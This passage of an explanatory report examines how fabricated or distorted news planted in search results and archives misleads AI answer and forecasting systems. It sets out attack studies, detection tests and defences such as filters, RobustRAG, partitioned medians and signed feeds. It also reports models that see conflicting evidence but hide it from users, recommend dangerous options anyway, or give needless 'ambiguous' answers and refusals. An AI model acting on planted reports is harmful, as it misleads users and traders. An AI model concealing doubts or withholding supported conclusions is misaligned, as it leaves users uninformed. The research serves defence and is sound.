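Google changed its spam policy in 2026 to state that manipulating its AI search answers breaks the rules. According to India TV's summary of a BBC report, Google describes the change as a clarification of what it already did, while experts quoted in the report expect it to act more firmly against offending sites. The policy gives Google a clear reason to demote or remove a page, but Google still has to find the page first. The scammers' numbers that Couch-Friedman found in October were fraudulent regardless of the policy change.

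Google also told the Dark Sourcery researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Google told The Points Guy that it detects and removes such spam and was strengthening its systems, so Globes goes a little too far in presenting the exclusion as a refusal of responsibility. But the exclusion means that people who search for planted content get no reward for it, unlike people who find software bugs.

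OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe their defences when the BBC asked. India TV reports that researchers have noticed chatbots warning users more often, expressing less confidence or leaving out doubtful sources, but it gives no figures.

Most known fixes followed a complaint. DuckDuckGo corrected the rabies answer after users pointed it out, and the cloned shops disappeared from ChatGPT's index after Ask Silver found them. Removing one page may not be enough, because Dark Sourcery's scammers post thousands of new ones each day. Archived copies of deleted pages can also still feed AI answers, according to Globes.

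Websites that host planted content can remove it before it reaches a search engine. Reddit told AdNews that its recent changes block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. These figures measure what people see on Reddit, so they don't show how much planted text still reaches a search engine.

### What nobody has measured

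No one knows how common planted content is in AI answers. The cases above were discovered because pranksters announced their success, a company searched for planted content or a victim complained. An unannounced change to the answer about a little-known medicine or a small company would probably go unnoticed. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of real questions and a way to check the answers. AI companies have the questions, but publishing them would raise privacy problems.

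It is also unclear how often users act on what they read. The Globes article claims that 92% of users accept AI answers as fact without checking them, but attributes this only to "studies". Even a reliable survey figure wouldn't show how many people go on to call a number or enter their card details. Banks and card companies could help measure this by asking people who report fraud where they found the scammer's contact details.

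It is hard to tell whether products are getting better, even where somebody has repeated a test. In August 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims about the news in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share in which they corrected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, an increase of 9 percentage points rather than 17. The companies have since replaced those models, and the test covered false news claims in general, so it provides little evidence about fake helplines or counterfeit shops in 2026.

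## Why is it hard for a model to tell a false report from a true one?

A system that finds a planted page often has little besides the page's words to judge it by. Sometimes those words aren't enough to tell whether the page is true, however well the system reads them.

### The same report in two worlds

Zhang and Stadie's experiment used an invented $2.5 billion fine against Disney by the US Federal Trade Commission. A news report of such a fine could have exactly the same wording whether the commission had imposed it or somebody had made it up. A system that sees only the text has to treat the true report and the false one the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them whether it accepts both or rejects both.

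Answering with a probability spreads the error out but doesn't remove it. If the system gives the fine a probability of p, its squared error is (1 − p)² where the fine is real and p² where it isn't. The sum,

(1 − p)² + p²,

is never less than 0.5, which it reaches when p is one half. A larger model can't get below that, because the limit comes from the input.

To do better, the system needs information that differs between the two worlds:

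- Independent reports. If the fine is real, other newsrooms will call the commission and write their own stories. Copies of the original report don't count, because an attacker can post copies too.
- Provenance. A record outside the attacker's control may show who published the report and when. A news agency's name in the text is no help, since both worlds contain the same text.
- Direct records. The commission announces its penalties on its own website, and Disney would probably have to tell its investors about one this large.
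- Later events. Disney pays, appeals or denies that there was ever a fine. This may come too late for a program that trades within minutes.

A model's training can supply the missing information about older subjects, but not about recent news. Zhang and Stadie checked this before each of their test periods by asking the models, without search, about some 20 dated events from 2026. Every model answered "unknown" every time.

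### Traces that forgers leave

The argument holds only if the two texts are identical, and a real forger may not manage that. Forgers have to guess how a genuine report of the event would read, and they make mistakes. Detection from text alone can therefore work, but only while forgers keep making the mistakes it relies on.

Some fabricated reports carry traces of having been written by a language model. Lu and Zhang found that their fabricated articles were more predictable than genuine news, with a median perplexity of 2.9 compared with 8.9. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine articles caught all of the fabricated ones. When they changed how the model generated its text, the median rose to 5.8 and the cut-off caught only 31%, though the articles moved forecasts about as far as before. Zhang and Stadie used a different detector of machine-written text, which placed about a third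 of their fabricated stock articles outside the range of genuine news, but only 4 of 230 articles written for prediction-market questions. Schuster and colleagues' objection to such detectors still applies, since the fact that a machine wrote an article isn't evidence that it is false.

False reports can also contain factual traces, such as the names of people who don't exist. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write misleading news articles, then looked up the names in them. The articles tended to combine real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with invented people. Depending on the model, 52% to 90% of the institutions existed, but only 5% to 36% of the people and 2% to 6% of the contact details. Each model reused a few of its invented experts, and many of the made-up phone numbers followed the same pattern. Looking up an expert in a staff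 directory adds outside information, so it can distinguish a false report from a true one when the text alone can't. It won't detect a report whose only invention is a quotation attributed to a real official.

General knowledge can also expose a false claim about a recent event. In the 2026 paper *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, a language model sorted 240 false claims that an AI had written about events after the model's training ended. It classified 108 as claims it had no basis to judge and 122 as claims it could judge from general knowledge. It had no basis to judge only 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, perhaps because conspiracy theories about the forum long predate that meeting. For the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, the share was between 55% and 63%. But an attacker who wants to move a forecast can choose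 an ordinary-sounding event, such as a regulator fining a company today, which general knowledge does little to confirm or rule out.

### How far should one report move a forecast?

A system that can't verify a report still has to decide how much weight to give it. Bayes' rule shows how, using numbers invented here for illustration. Suppose the fine has a 5% chance before any news arrives. If the fine is real, a report of it appears with 90% probability. If it isn't, a mistake or a rumour still produces such a report 1% of the time. Once a report appears, the probability of the fine is

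(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.045 ÷ 0.0545 ≈ 83%.

Now suppose an attacker also plants a report in 30% of the cases where there is no fine. The chance of seeing a report without a fine rises from 1% to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30, or about 31%. The probability of the fine is then

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.95 × 0.307) ≈ 13%.

The report reads exactly as it did before. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of attack.

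| Share of no-fine cases in which an attacker plants a report | Probability of the fine after one report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 4% | 49% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 13% |

In every row, a model should raise its estimate after reading the report. Even when attacks are common, one report should raise it from 5% to 13%. So although the high reversal rates in the forecasting experiments show that attackers can exploit these systems, they don't prove that the models reason badly about the evidence they are given. To discount a report correctly, a model needs to know how common attacks are, and it can't learn that from the report. The average rate of attacks across all news would also mislead it, because attackers choose their targets and will probably prefer questions on which somebody can make money.

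By the same arithmetic, a second report from an outlet where the attacker can't publish would raise the 13% in the bottom row to 93%, if that outlet would independently carry the story at the same rates of 90% and 1%. If the attacker planted both reports, the second hardly changes the probability, because the two would appear together whether or not there was a fine. Lu and Zhang's five fabricated articles about Tether had a single origin, so together they deserved little more weight than one of them.

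If the other outlet has had time to cover the fine and hasn't, the probability that the report is true drops from 13% to under 2%. A lack of coverage in the first few minutes is much weaker evidence, since a true story may also start with one newsroom.

### Asking the model directly

Zhang and Stadie tested whether models could recognise their fabricated articles. They used 195 sets of five passages, each with one fabricated article and four passages of genuine news. They showed a model each of the 975 passages on its own, with the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of flagged passages that were fabricated.

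| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 27% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 35% |

Catching 98% of fabricated articles doesn't by itself show that a model can tell false reports from true ones, because a model that flagged every article would catch 100%. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all the fabricated articles but also rejected two-thirds of the genuine news.

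In the test, one passage in five was fabricated, but the share in a real news archive is presumably much lower. If it were one in 1,000, an archive of 100,000 passages would contain 100 fabricated ones. The models would flag about 98 of these, along with about 45,700 of the 99,900 genuine passages, so only about 0.2% of the flagged passages would be fabricated. With GLM, the most selective of the four models, the figure would be about 0.5%.

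Three of the models flagged every fabricated article, so any passage they didn't flag was genuine. But in a related test of distorted articles, three of the models flagged 35% of the distorted articles and 34% of the genuine passages, so their verdicts were practically no help in identifying the distorted ones.

The models did much better when they were told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. They picked the right one in 94% of the sets, while guessing would have been right in 20%. This information lets a model compare the passages without having to decide how likely a fabrication must be before flagging it. For example, a model might rate the genuine passages as 60% likely to be fabricated and the invented one as 90% likely. It would then flag all five if it judged them separately, but it would still pick the invented one if asked to choose.

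The models can pick out the more suspicious text to some extent, but they may not be detecting falsehood. Most of the fabricated stock articles reported something dramatic, so a model could have scored well by picking the most dramatic passage, and might have picked a report of a real $2.5 billion fine for the same reason. Testing the models on a set of five genuine passages, one of them as dramatic as the fabricated articles, would help show whether they were detecting falsehood or drama.

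Models can also be too hesitant when they have good evidence. *LiveFact* (2026), a fake-news benchmark that takes account of when evidence became available, lets models answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". Leading models often chose "ambiguous" even when the evidence they had was enough to show that a claim was fake. One model refused to answer at all about a fabricated claim involving military action. Looking up independent reports doesn't help a system that then declines to draw a conclusion from them.

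### Doubts that don't change the answer

Models that readily suspected fabrication when asked about it rarely raised the possibility when forecasting. Zhang and Stadie had another model label the explanations that accompanied the attacked forecasts, and checked a sample of the labels themselves. The forecasting models questioned whether the invented event was real in only 4% to 6% of explanations. The event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts from systems that searched once. In the two larger systems, the figures were 77% for forecasts by the AIA Forecaster's agents and 80% for the Grok system's runs.

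The forecasting prompt warned that the evidence might be unreliable and should be weighed critically. But it also asked for an explanation of only two or three sentences, so the explanations may have omitted some doubts. The contrast also doesn't mean that the models had identified the article as false without saying so. The same models would have labeled nearly half of the genuine news as fabricated, so their suspicion of any one passage was weak evidence that it was false.

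The AIA Forecaster's supervisor gave better reasons for doubt. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage, which can differ between a true story and a false one. However, the supervisor is allowed to replace the agents' average only when its confidence is high, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs. A supervisor that questions the evidence will seldom report high confidence, so it usually leaves in place an average that the fabricated article has already moved.

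When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor intervened slightly more often, in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those 15, it moved the forecast towards the fabricated article, which the supervisor had also found in its own searches.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap between noticing a contradiction and acting on it. The conversations covered health, finance, technical safety and the environment, and documents accumulated over four turns, some of them misleading. The user asked the model to reconcile the conflicting documents in the third turn and asked what to do in the fourth. The study compared the recommendations of models that had acknowledged the contradiction with those of models that had not.

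Acknowledging conflicting evidence made almost no difference to how often the models recommended something dangerous. In the answers that people labelled, the rate differed by about two percentage points at most for each of the four main models. In a typical failure, the model noted the conflict and then recommended the dangerous option anyway. Telling the models they could express uncertainty made them mention conflicts far more often. It also cut Qwen2.5-7B's dangerous answers from 15% to 8% by the human count, but none of the prompts tested made Llama-3-8B safer.

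The human labels matter here because the automated judges flagged two to four times as much danger as people did, often by misclassifying a safe discussion of a risk as dangerous advice. That error could make answers that mention a conflict look worse than they were. The team also detected acknowledgements by searching for keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of them. Yu and colleagues call their study a qualitative diagnosis, which seems right. Their four main models have at most 8 billion parameters and are small and old by 2026 standards.

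*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. In each of the five models it tested, pointing out a conflict between a document and the model's memory was strongly associated with keeping the remembered answer. The results probably differ because the models could have learned the answers to these questions in training. A model that firmly remembers an answer has a reason to notice the conflict and can return to that answer, but it has no remembered answer for breaking news.

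Even then, the user may not hear about the conflict. Gemini and two open models in that study mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap with conflicting instructions instead of conflicting evidence. Models recognised the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it directly, but pointed it out unprompted in only 22%. Questioning a model directly is therefore a poor way to predict what it will mention, or act on, during another task.

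### Cheap to write, expensive to check

When the text doesn't show whether a report is true, somebody has to look for evidence elsewhere, which takes far more work than writing the article did. Huang and colleagues measured the difference. They gave seven models 60 topics from recent news and asked for both fabricated articles and misleading rewrites of genuine ones, using seven methods to get the models to comply. They count 5,880 articles, although some attempts ended in a refusal or unusable output.

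GPT-5.2 then scored each article from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: how many checkable claims it made, how much harm it could do if people believed it, how authoritative its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism, and how much work it would take to check. The scores describe how an article looks to an editor deciding what to check first, before investigating it. They don't measure whether readers would believe the article or whether a fact-checker would misjudge it.

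A separate agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the web to check each article's claims. The apparent authority of an article's sources had little to do with how many of its claims the agent could support. The rewrites were harder to dismiss than the fabrications. Depending on the method, the agent found support for 25% to 83% of the claims in rewrites, compared with 10% to 53% in fabricated articles and about 96% in the genuine originals.

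The benchmark's overall score is the average of the five dimensions multiplied by how often a model complied and produced a usable article. Simply asking for a fabricated article scored 7.7% and the most effective method scored 69%, but most of that gap reflects how often the models refused. The resulting articles looked about equally hard to check, at 54.9% and 55.4% of the maximum.

Using a model as the judge adds further limits. Two of the researchers scored 100 articles by hand, and a member of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's verification team reviewed their scores. The researchers used half of the articles to adjust GPT-5.2's instructions and the other half to test it. Its agreement with the two people met at least the usual standard for tentative conclusions, and was highest on how authoritative the sources looked. Other models applied the same scale differently. Gemini 3.1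 scored articles too highly when they were packed with the names of institutions, and Claude Opus 4.7 underrated harm when an article presented a decision as protective. The agreement shows that GPT-5.2 applies the scale much as these two researchers do. It would take a test in a newsroom to find out whether busy staff would put the high-scoring articles at the front of their queue.

The cost figures depend less on such judgements. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check with the agent, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because some models generate articles much more cheaply than others. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article, and web searches made up about two-thirds of that.

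These figures exclude the cost of the attacker's failed attempts and of getting an article published where a system will find it. They also exclude the cost of checking claims that a web search can't settle. Those checks need an expert or private records and would cost much more than 18 cents.

The ratio also holds only if the checker already knows which article to check. If one text in 1,000 is fabricated, and genuine texts cost as much to check as false ones, checking every text costs about $179 for each fabricated one. Checking only the texts that the models in Zhang and Stadie's test would flag lowers this to about $82, but would miss most distorted articles.

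## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A model can't reliably recognise a false report from its text, so every defence makes some mistakes. Some defences remove passages that look fabricated, which also removes some genuine news. Others keep the passages but limit how much any one of them can change the answer, which also limits the effect of true reports. These losses occur even when nobody is attacking.

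It is hard to measure how much a defence changes decisions when there is no attack, because forecasts vary from run to run anyway. When Zhang and Stadie ran their undefended single-search forecaster a second time with no fabricated article, 18% of its decisions changed between "up", "down" and "too small to act on". For a forecaster that takes the median of eight runs, 9% changed. If 27% of decisions change when a defence is added and there is no fabricated article, the defence therefore causes only part of that change.

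### Removing suspicious passages

A passage filter checks retrieved text before the model uses it to answer. Zhang and Stadie's version asks the forecasting model about each of the five retrieved passages separately, as in their test described earlier, then discards the flagged passages and forecasts from the rest. Two commercial products, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, also screen retrieved text, but they look for planted instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant material, none of which appears in a plainly written false news story.

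The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% rate when the system never retrieved the article. Little of the attack's effect therefore remained. On stock questions from ForecastBench, the reversal rate fell from 67% to 17%. The filter also eliminated the undefended system's 25-point loss of accuracy on those stock questions when the attacker pushed the forecast in a direction that turned out to be wrong.

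But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine recent articles that the team used as controls. In 5% of runs it removed everything, so the model had to forecast from the question alone. On clean runs it changed 27% of decisions, about 9 percentage points more than a plain re-run did. Filtering most affected the forecasts that people would act on. Of the clean forecasts large enough to act on, only 37% were still large enough, and in the same direction, after filtering. Some of the rest would have changed in a plain re-run too.

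The filter didn't measurably reduce accuracy on clean runs. That is weak reassurance, because these forecasters had little accuracy to lose.

The filter removed only 35% of distorted articles, and 32% of opposing forecasts reversed with or without it. Distorting a real report is a weaker attack than inventing one, but the filter offers no protection against it.

Relevance filters offer little protection against this attack. One of Zhang and Stadie's forecasters graded each passage and dropped those it judged incorrect, but a fabricated article still reversed 84% of its opposing forecasts. In Lu and Zhang's system, which rated relevance from 1 to 6, fabricated articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4.

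A kind of filter that needs fewer resources looks for the predictability of machine-written text. Lu and Zhang's cut-off, described earlier, caught every fabricated article when the same model wrote the articles and measured their predictability, and 92% when the models differed. When the pair generated less predictable articles, the attack still reversed 67% of opposing forecasts with the filter, compared with 75% without it. The filter also rejected 5% of genuine articles, and it probably disproportionately affects honest publishers who use a language model to draft or translate.

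### Keeping one document out of most answers

Partitioned retrieval limits the damage a planted article can do without requiring anyone to judge whether the article is true. The best-known design, RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*), has the model answer from each passage separately and then aggregates the answers. If the search returns ten passages, the model answers the question ten times, and a single planted passage can corrupt only one of those answers.

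Combining the answers is the difficult part, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word, and the model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords, without the passages. Another version works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when given each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

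These limits make it possible to prove that some answers are safe. The proof, called a certificate, is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question. Suppose the attacker controls at most k′ of the k retrieved passages. Among the votes from the k − k′ honest passages, let the leading answer have v₁ and the runner-up v₂. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the result can't change if

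v₁ − v₂ > k′.

If one of ten passages is planted, the other nine give honest votes. If six are for Everest and three for K2, the lead of three is greater than the attacker's one vote, so nothing written in the planted passage can change the result. If the honest votes split five to four, the lead is only one and there is no guarantee. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

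With no attack, a system using Llama 2 answered 78% of multiple-choice questions about current events correctly with the defence and 79% without it. For 69% of the questions, the certificate guaranteed that no single planted passage could have made the answer wrong. Free-text answers were harder to certify. With Mistral 7B and the keyword version, accuracy without an attack was 71%, but the certificate covered only 38% of questions.

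Xiang and colleagues also tested that system against actual planted claims. It answered 72% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%. The undefended system got 16% right and gave the attacker's answer to 80%. The 72% is the result against one attack, while the 38% is the guaranteed minimum against any attack with one passage. Each set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

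The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The increase was less than tenfold because each of the ten calls reads one short passage. Long answers lost more quality. On a test of writing short biographies, Mistral's score fell from 78 to 65 with the keyword version and to 71 with the better of the token-by-token settings. Questions that need one fact from each of two documents are also a problem, because the system reads the documents separately. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

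The defence offers no guarantee once the attacker controls half of the passages. It also assumes that several honest passages contain the right answer, which is often untrue of news. If one newspaper correctly reports this morning that a merger has collapsed, but nine older articles describe it as going ahead, the system follows the majority and rejects the new report just as it would a planted article.

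### The median of eight forecasts

Forecasts are numbers, so they are simpler to combine. Zhang and Stadie split their archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each part and reported the median. With eight sorted values, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth.

Suppose the eight clean forecasts for a share are rises of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.6%. An attacker who wants the system to forecast a fall can make any corrupted run predict −5%. The table shows the worst case, in which the attacker corrupts the highest forecasts first.

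| Corrupted runs | Fourth and fifth values | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8%, 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.6%, 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.2%, 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | −5%, 0.2% | −2.4% |
| 5 | −5%, −5% | −5% |

The median stays within the range of the honest forecasts when three runs are corrupted, but with four it depends on how extreme the attacker's number is. One article can't pull the median outside that range but can shift it within the range, so Zhang and Stadie slightly overstate the protection when they say that one article can't move the median. If the honest forecasts disagree about whether a share will rise or fall, a small shift may change the predicted direction.

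In tests, a fabricated article placed in all eight runs of an undefended forecaster reversed 82% of opposing forecasts. Confining the article to one run cut that to 14%. When the partitioned system did its own searching, one article reversed 15%, and four articles covering the invented event from different angles reversed 38%. The same four articles reversed 33% in the undefended eight-run forecaster, so partitioning no longer helped.

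The attacker doesn't need to know how the operator has divided the archive. Four articles placed at random among eight parts land in four different parts 41% of the time, and can then reach four runs. The share of runs that retrieved a planted article rose from 14% with one article to 36% with four.

The 14% is slightly too high, since an article in one part should reach at most one run in eight, or 12.5%. This is probably because the archive splits long articles into passages and assigned each passage to a part separately, so one article could appear in two parts. Keeping all of an article's passages in the same part would fix that. Putting everything from one publisher in the same part would also stop an attacker with a single website from reaching several runs, though nobody has tested this on forecasters.

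Lu and Zhang's version makes one forecast from each retrieved article and one without any article, then takes the median. It cut the reversal rate for a single fabricated article from 56% to 18%, which they treat as no more than chance. With five fabricated articles supporting a yes answer, the rate fell only from 74% to 52%. The median covered about seven forecasts, so forecasts from five fabricated articles could form a majority.

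The effect on clean runs differed between the two studies. Lu and Zhang's forecaster became more accurate (its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222) because it no longer raised its estimate simply for having read more articles. A forecaster without that fault is unlikely to improve as much. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, partitioning changed 21% of clean decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run, and weakened the response to a genuine new article by about a third.

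### Searching for a consistent majority

RobustRAG's keyword version discards much of what the passages contain. To preserve that content, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) chooses which documents to trust and gives them to the model in full. The model first answers the question from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked search results.

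With GPT-4o-mini, ten documents and no attack, this method scored 80 on the biography test, compared with 81 for the undefended system and 61 for RobustRAG. On questions about current events, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 77% for the undefended system and 71% for RobustRAG. When the attacker controlled the top search result, accuracy was 70% with the defence and 49% without it. These last two figures are for planted instructions, but the paper reports similar trends for planted claims.

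The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it depends on how well the second model spots contradictions. It applies when the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the second model makes few errors and the number of documents is large. Shen and colleagues' model was right on about 91% of ordinary test pairs and 70% of pairs designed to be difficult. If the model made no mistakes, the method could withstand an attacker who controlled fewer than half of the documents.

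The two teams also disagree about whether search rank is evidence of reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have built up defences against manipulation for more than two decades, so the top positions are the hardest for an attacker to reach. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank or dates because attackers can manipulate both. Evidence from live products partly supports each view. New websites rarely appeared in the tests on invented topics, but scammers got their phone numbers into Google's results by breaking into established sites.

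Contradiction is also an unreliable sign of falsehood when the facts have just changed. A page that reports that a chief executive resigned yesterday contradicts every older page that names that person as chief executive. The largest group of consistent pages would then be the outdated one, unless the system considered the pages' dates.

RobustRAG is slow because it asks the model for many separate answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. It converts the retrieved texts into numbers that represent their meaning and forms every possible combination of n texts. It then looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations, and gives the model a weighted average of the texts in the combination at the region's centre.

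The method needs most combinations to be free of planted texts. If K is the number of retrieved texts and ε the number planted, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n),

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. Eight texts form 28 pairs. Two planted texts leave 15 clean pairs, just over half, while three leave only 10. In groups of three, the same eight texts form 56 combinations, and two planted texts leave only 20 clean ones. Larger groups therefore tolerate fewer planted texts.

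On MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions, PRA-RAG answered 71% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1% when a fifth of the retrieved texts were planted. Its proof limits how far the averaged representation can move but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The paper first says it assumes no clear separation between clean and planted texts, but later assumes one to argue that the centre will lie among the clean texts. That assumption is less likely to hold for distorted articles. If someone changes "profit" to "loss" in a report, its numerical representation should stay almost the same, so the method would probably group the altered report with the original.

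### Counting documents instead of pixels

Certificates for image classifiers usually cover attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. RobustRAG's certificate covers attacks that corrupt a limited number of passages, whatever the attacker writes in them, so it suits fabricated articles much better.

RobustRAG also seems to lose less clean accuracy than certified image classifiers do. Xiang and colleagues note that popular certified image classifiers lose 10 to 20 percentage points or more on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, while RobustRAG lost at most 7 on questions with short answers. The comparison is rough because the two guarantees cover different attacks.

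Both kinds of certificate can prevent an answer from changing when it should, as the earlier experiment on handwritten digits showed for images. A guarantee that one document in ten cannot change the answer does this when that document is the only one with the latest news. If it takes three honest reports to establish that something has changed, a system can safely ignore any two. When a document is the first report of an event, the system cannot safely ignore even one.

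### Filtering and partitioning together

A passage filter catches invented articles but misses distorted ones, and partitioning withstands one planted article but not several. Zhang and Stadie combined the two defences by filtering the passages within each of the eight parts. The table's values are percentages, and the last column shows the share of runs in which a planted article was still in the context after filtering.

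| Attack | Reversal, partitioning only | Reversal, both defences | Runs still exposed, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fabricated article | 15.4 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 fabricated articles, different angles | 38.5 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 distorted article | 11.5 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 distorted versions | 16.7 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| 8 distorted versions | 18.5 | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| 16 distorted versions | 25.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |

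About 9% of opposing forecasts reversed in a re-run with no attack, so the combination stopped both four-article attacks almost completely. Against sixteen distorted versions, the reversal rate rose to 18%. This met the rule the team had set before the test, which counted the defence as beaten if the rate rose by at least 10 points from its value at four articles and chance was an unlikely explanation. However, the test used only 42 questions, and the difference between 18% and the 9% re-run rate could still be chance. The defence had clearly weakened, but it is uncertain by how much.

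Combining filtering with partitioning changed 29% of decisions on clean runs, compared with 25% for partitioning alone and 9% for a plain re-run. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. Each forecast needed 48 model calls, 40 for filtering and 8 for forecasting, while the simplest undefended forecaster needed one.

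Dividing the archive in advance also requires the operator to control it. Zhang and Stadie conclude that systems searching the open web can't use this defence, and that of the defences they tested, only the filter is available to them. Their conclusion holds for the version they tested but is too pessimistic about the general idea, because a system can separate passages after the search returns them, as RobustRAG does. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Google results. A forecasting system with ten agents could similarly give each agent results from different websites. Zhang and Stadie list this among the controls they did not test, so its protection and drawbacks are unknown.

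Each figure so far covers only the attacks that one team chose to run. The benchmark of thirteen attacks and seven defences described earlier tests question-answering systems more broadly, and Zhang and Stadie report that it found current defences don't generalise. In their own tests, too, each defence looked strong until they changed the attack slightly. They didn't test an attacker who refines articles against the filter, and such an attacker would probably make the filter look weaker still.

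### Trusting the publisher

Source rules filter articles by publisher without judging the text. Lu and Zhang tried an allow-list that admitted only the 2,000 publishers with the most articles in their archive. Against five fabricated articles from obscure websites, it cut the reversal rate from 74% to 14%, about what chance alone would produce. When they relabelled the same articles with the names of listed publishers, the rate rose to 77%.

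The list failed because it checked a label that came with the article, and whoever supplies the article can put any name there. Lu and Zhang conclude that source rules need provenance that an attacker can't forge, such as verified web domains or signed feeds. In a signed feed, the publisher uses a secret key to produce a code for each article, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, uses the same principle to attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, known as content credentials. Its developers designed it mainly for images, audio and video.

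A valid signature shows that the text is exactly what somebody with the publisher's key signed. A trusted time-stamp can show that the text existed by a certain date. These checks would expose the forged labels in Lu and Zhang's test, as well as altered copies of signed articles, which passage filters usually miss. But the system has to reject or discount unsigned articles, or the attacker can publish the altered copy without a signature.

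A signature can't show that an article is true. The Walmart and Avon hoaxes went out through genuine channels, so both could have carried valid signatures from the services that distributed them. Zhang and Stadie point out that an allow-list would probably admit paid press-release services for the same reason. Neither forecasting study measured how well signed feeds would work.

#### The cost to small and new publishers

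Lu and Zhang's list excluded about 8,600 of 10,600 publishers. They report no loss of accuracy, since the Brier score on clean runs was 0.248 with the list and 0.250 without it. But this forecaster did better with no news at all, so the test couldn't have shown whether the list removed useful reports. A local newspaper may be the first to report that a factory is closing, and a forecaster with this list would have to wait until a larger outlet repeated the story.

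The number of articles a site publishes is also a poor measure of its reliability. A list based on volume might include some of the Pravda network's sites but would leave out a careful specialist newsletter.

Signing articles should be easier for a small publisher than becoming one of the 2,000 largest. The publisher would still need software and a safe place for its key, and the system's operator would have to decide which keys to trust. If the operator trusts only publishers with a long record, new ones are still excluded. The operator could instead give reports from unfamiliar publishers a low weight. Zhang and Stadie suggest weighting passages by provenance or by how long they have been in the index, but nobody has tested how much protection this would give. Weighting by time in the index would also penalise breaking news.

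### Waiting for a second source

Under a corroboration rule, a system does not act on a report until independent sources confirm it. Both forecasting papers recommend this but did not test it. Zhang and Stadie add that a system should count near-identical articles as one source, which would stop an attacker from confirming a story with copies of it.

Counting sources by comparing texts would probably not be enough. The four articles that defeated partitioned retrieval all told the same invented story, but one reported on earnings, one on competitors, one on the share price and one on the wider economy, so software that groups similar texts might count them as four sources. A better test of independence is who published each article and where they got the information, which again requires establishing provenance.

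The rule also delays the system's response to true stories. Suppose, for illustration, that a second newsroom confirms 20% of true stories within ten minutes. A system that requires two sources would then ignore the other 80% for at least ten minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a forecast about next year's election, but a trader would lose most of the value of reading the news quickly. Zhang and Stadie note that nobody has measured how much genuine news such a rule would discard.

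A softer rule would discount an event that only one source reports. The supervisor in the AIA Forecaster often detected such events but had no instruction to act on them. Zhang and Stadie suggest adding that instruction, which would require no extra model calls, but nobody has tried it.

The closest existing test is Lu and Zhang's calibrated forecaster, which was instructed to be sceptical of speculative and single-source reports. Five fabricated articles still reversed 77% of its opposing forecasts, slightly more than the 74% for the version without those instructions. This doesn't show that discounting fails, because with five articles in the archive the invented event usually didn't look like a single-source report, and the calibrated version also kept fewer documents. But the result suggests that a written instruction is a poor substitute for a rule that counts sources.

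### Declining to answer

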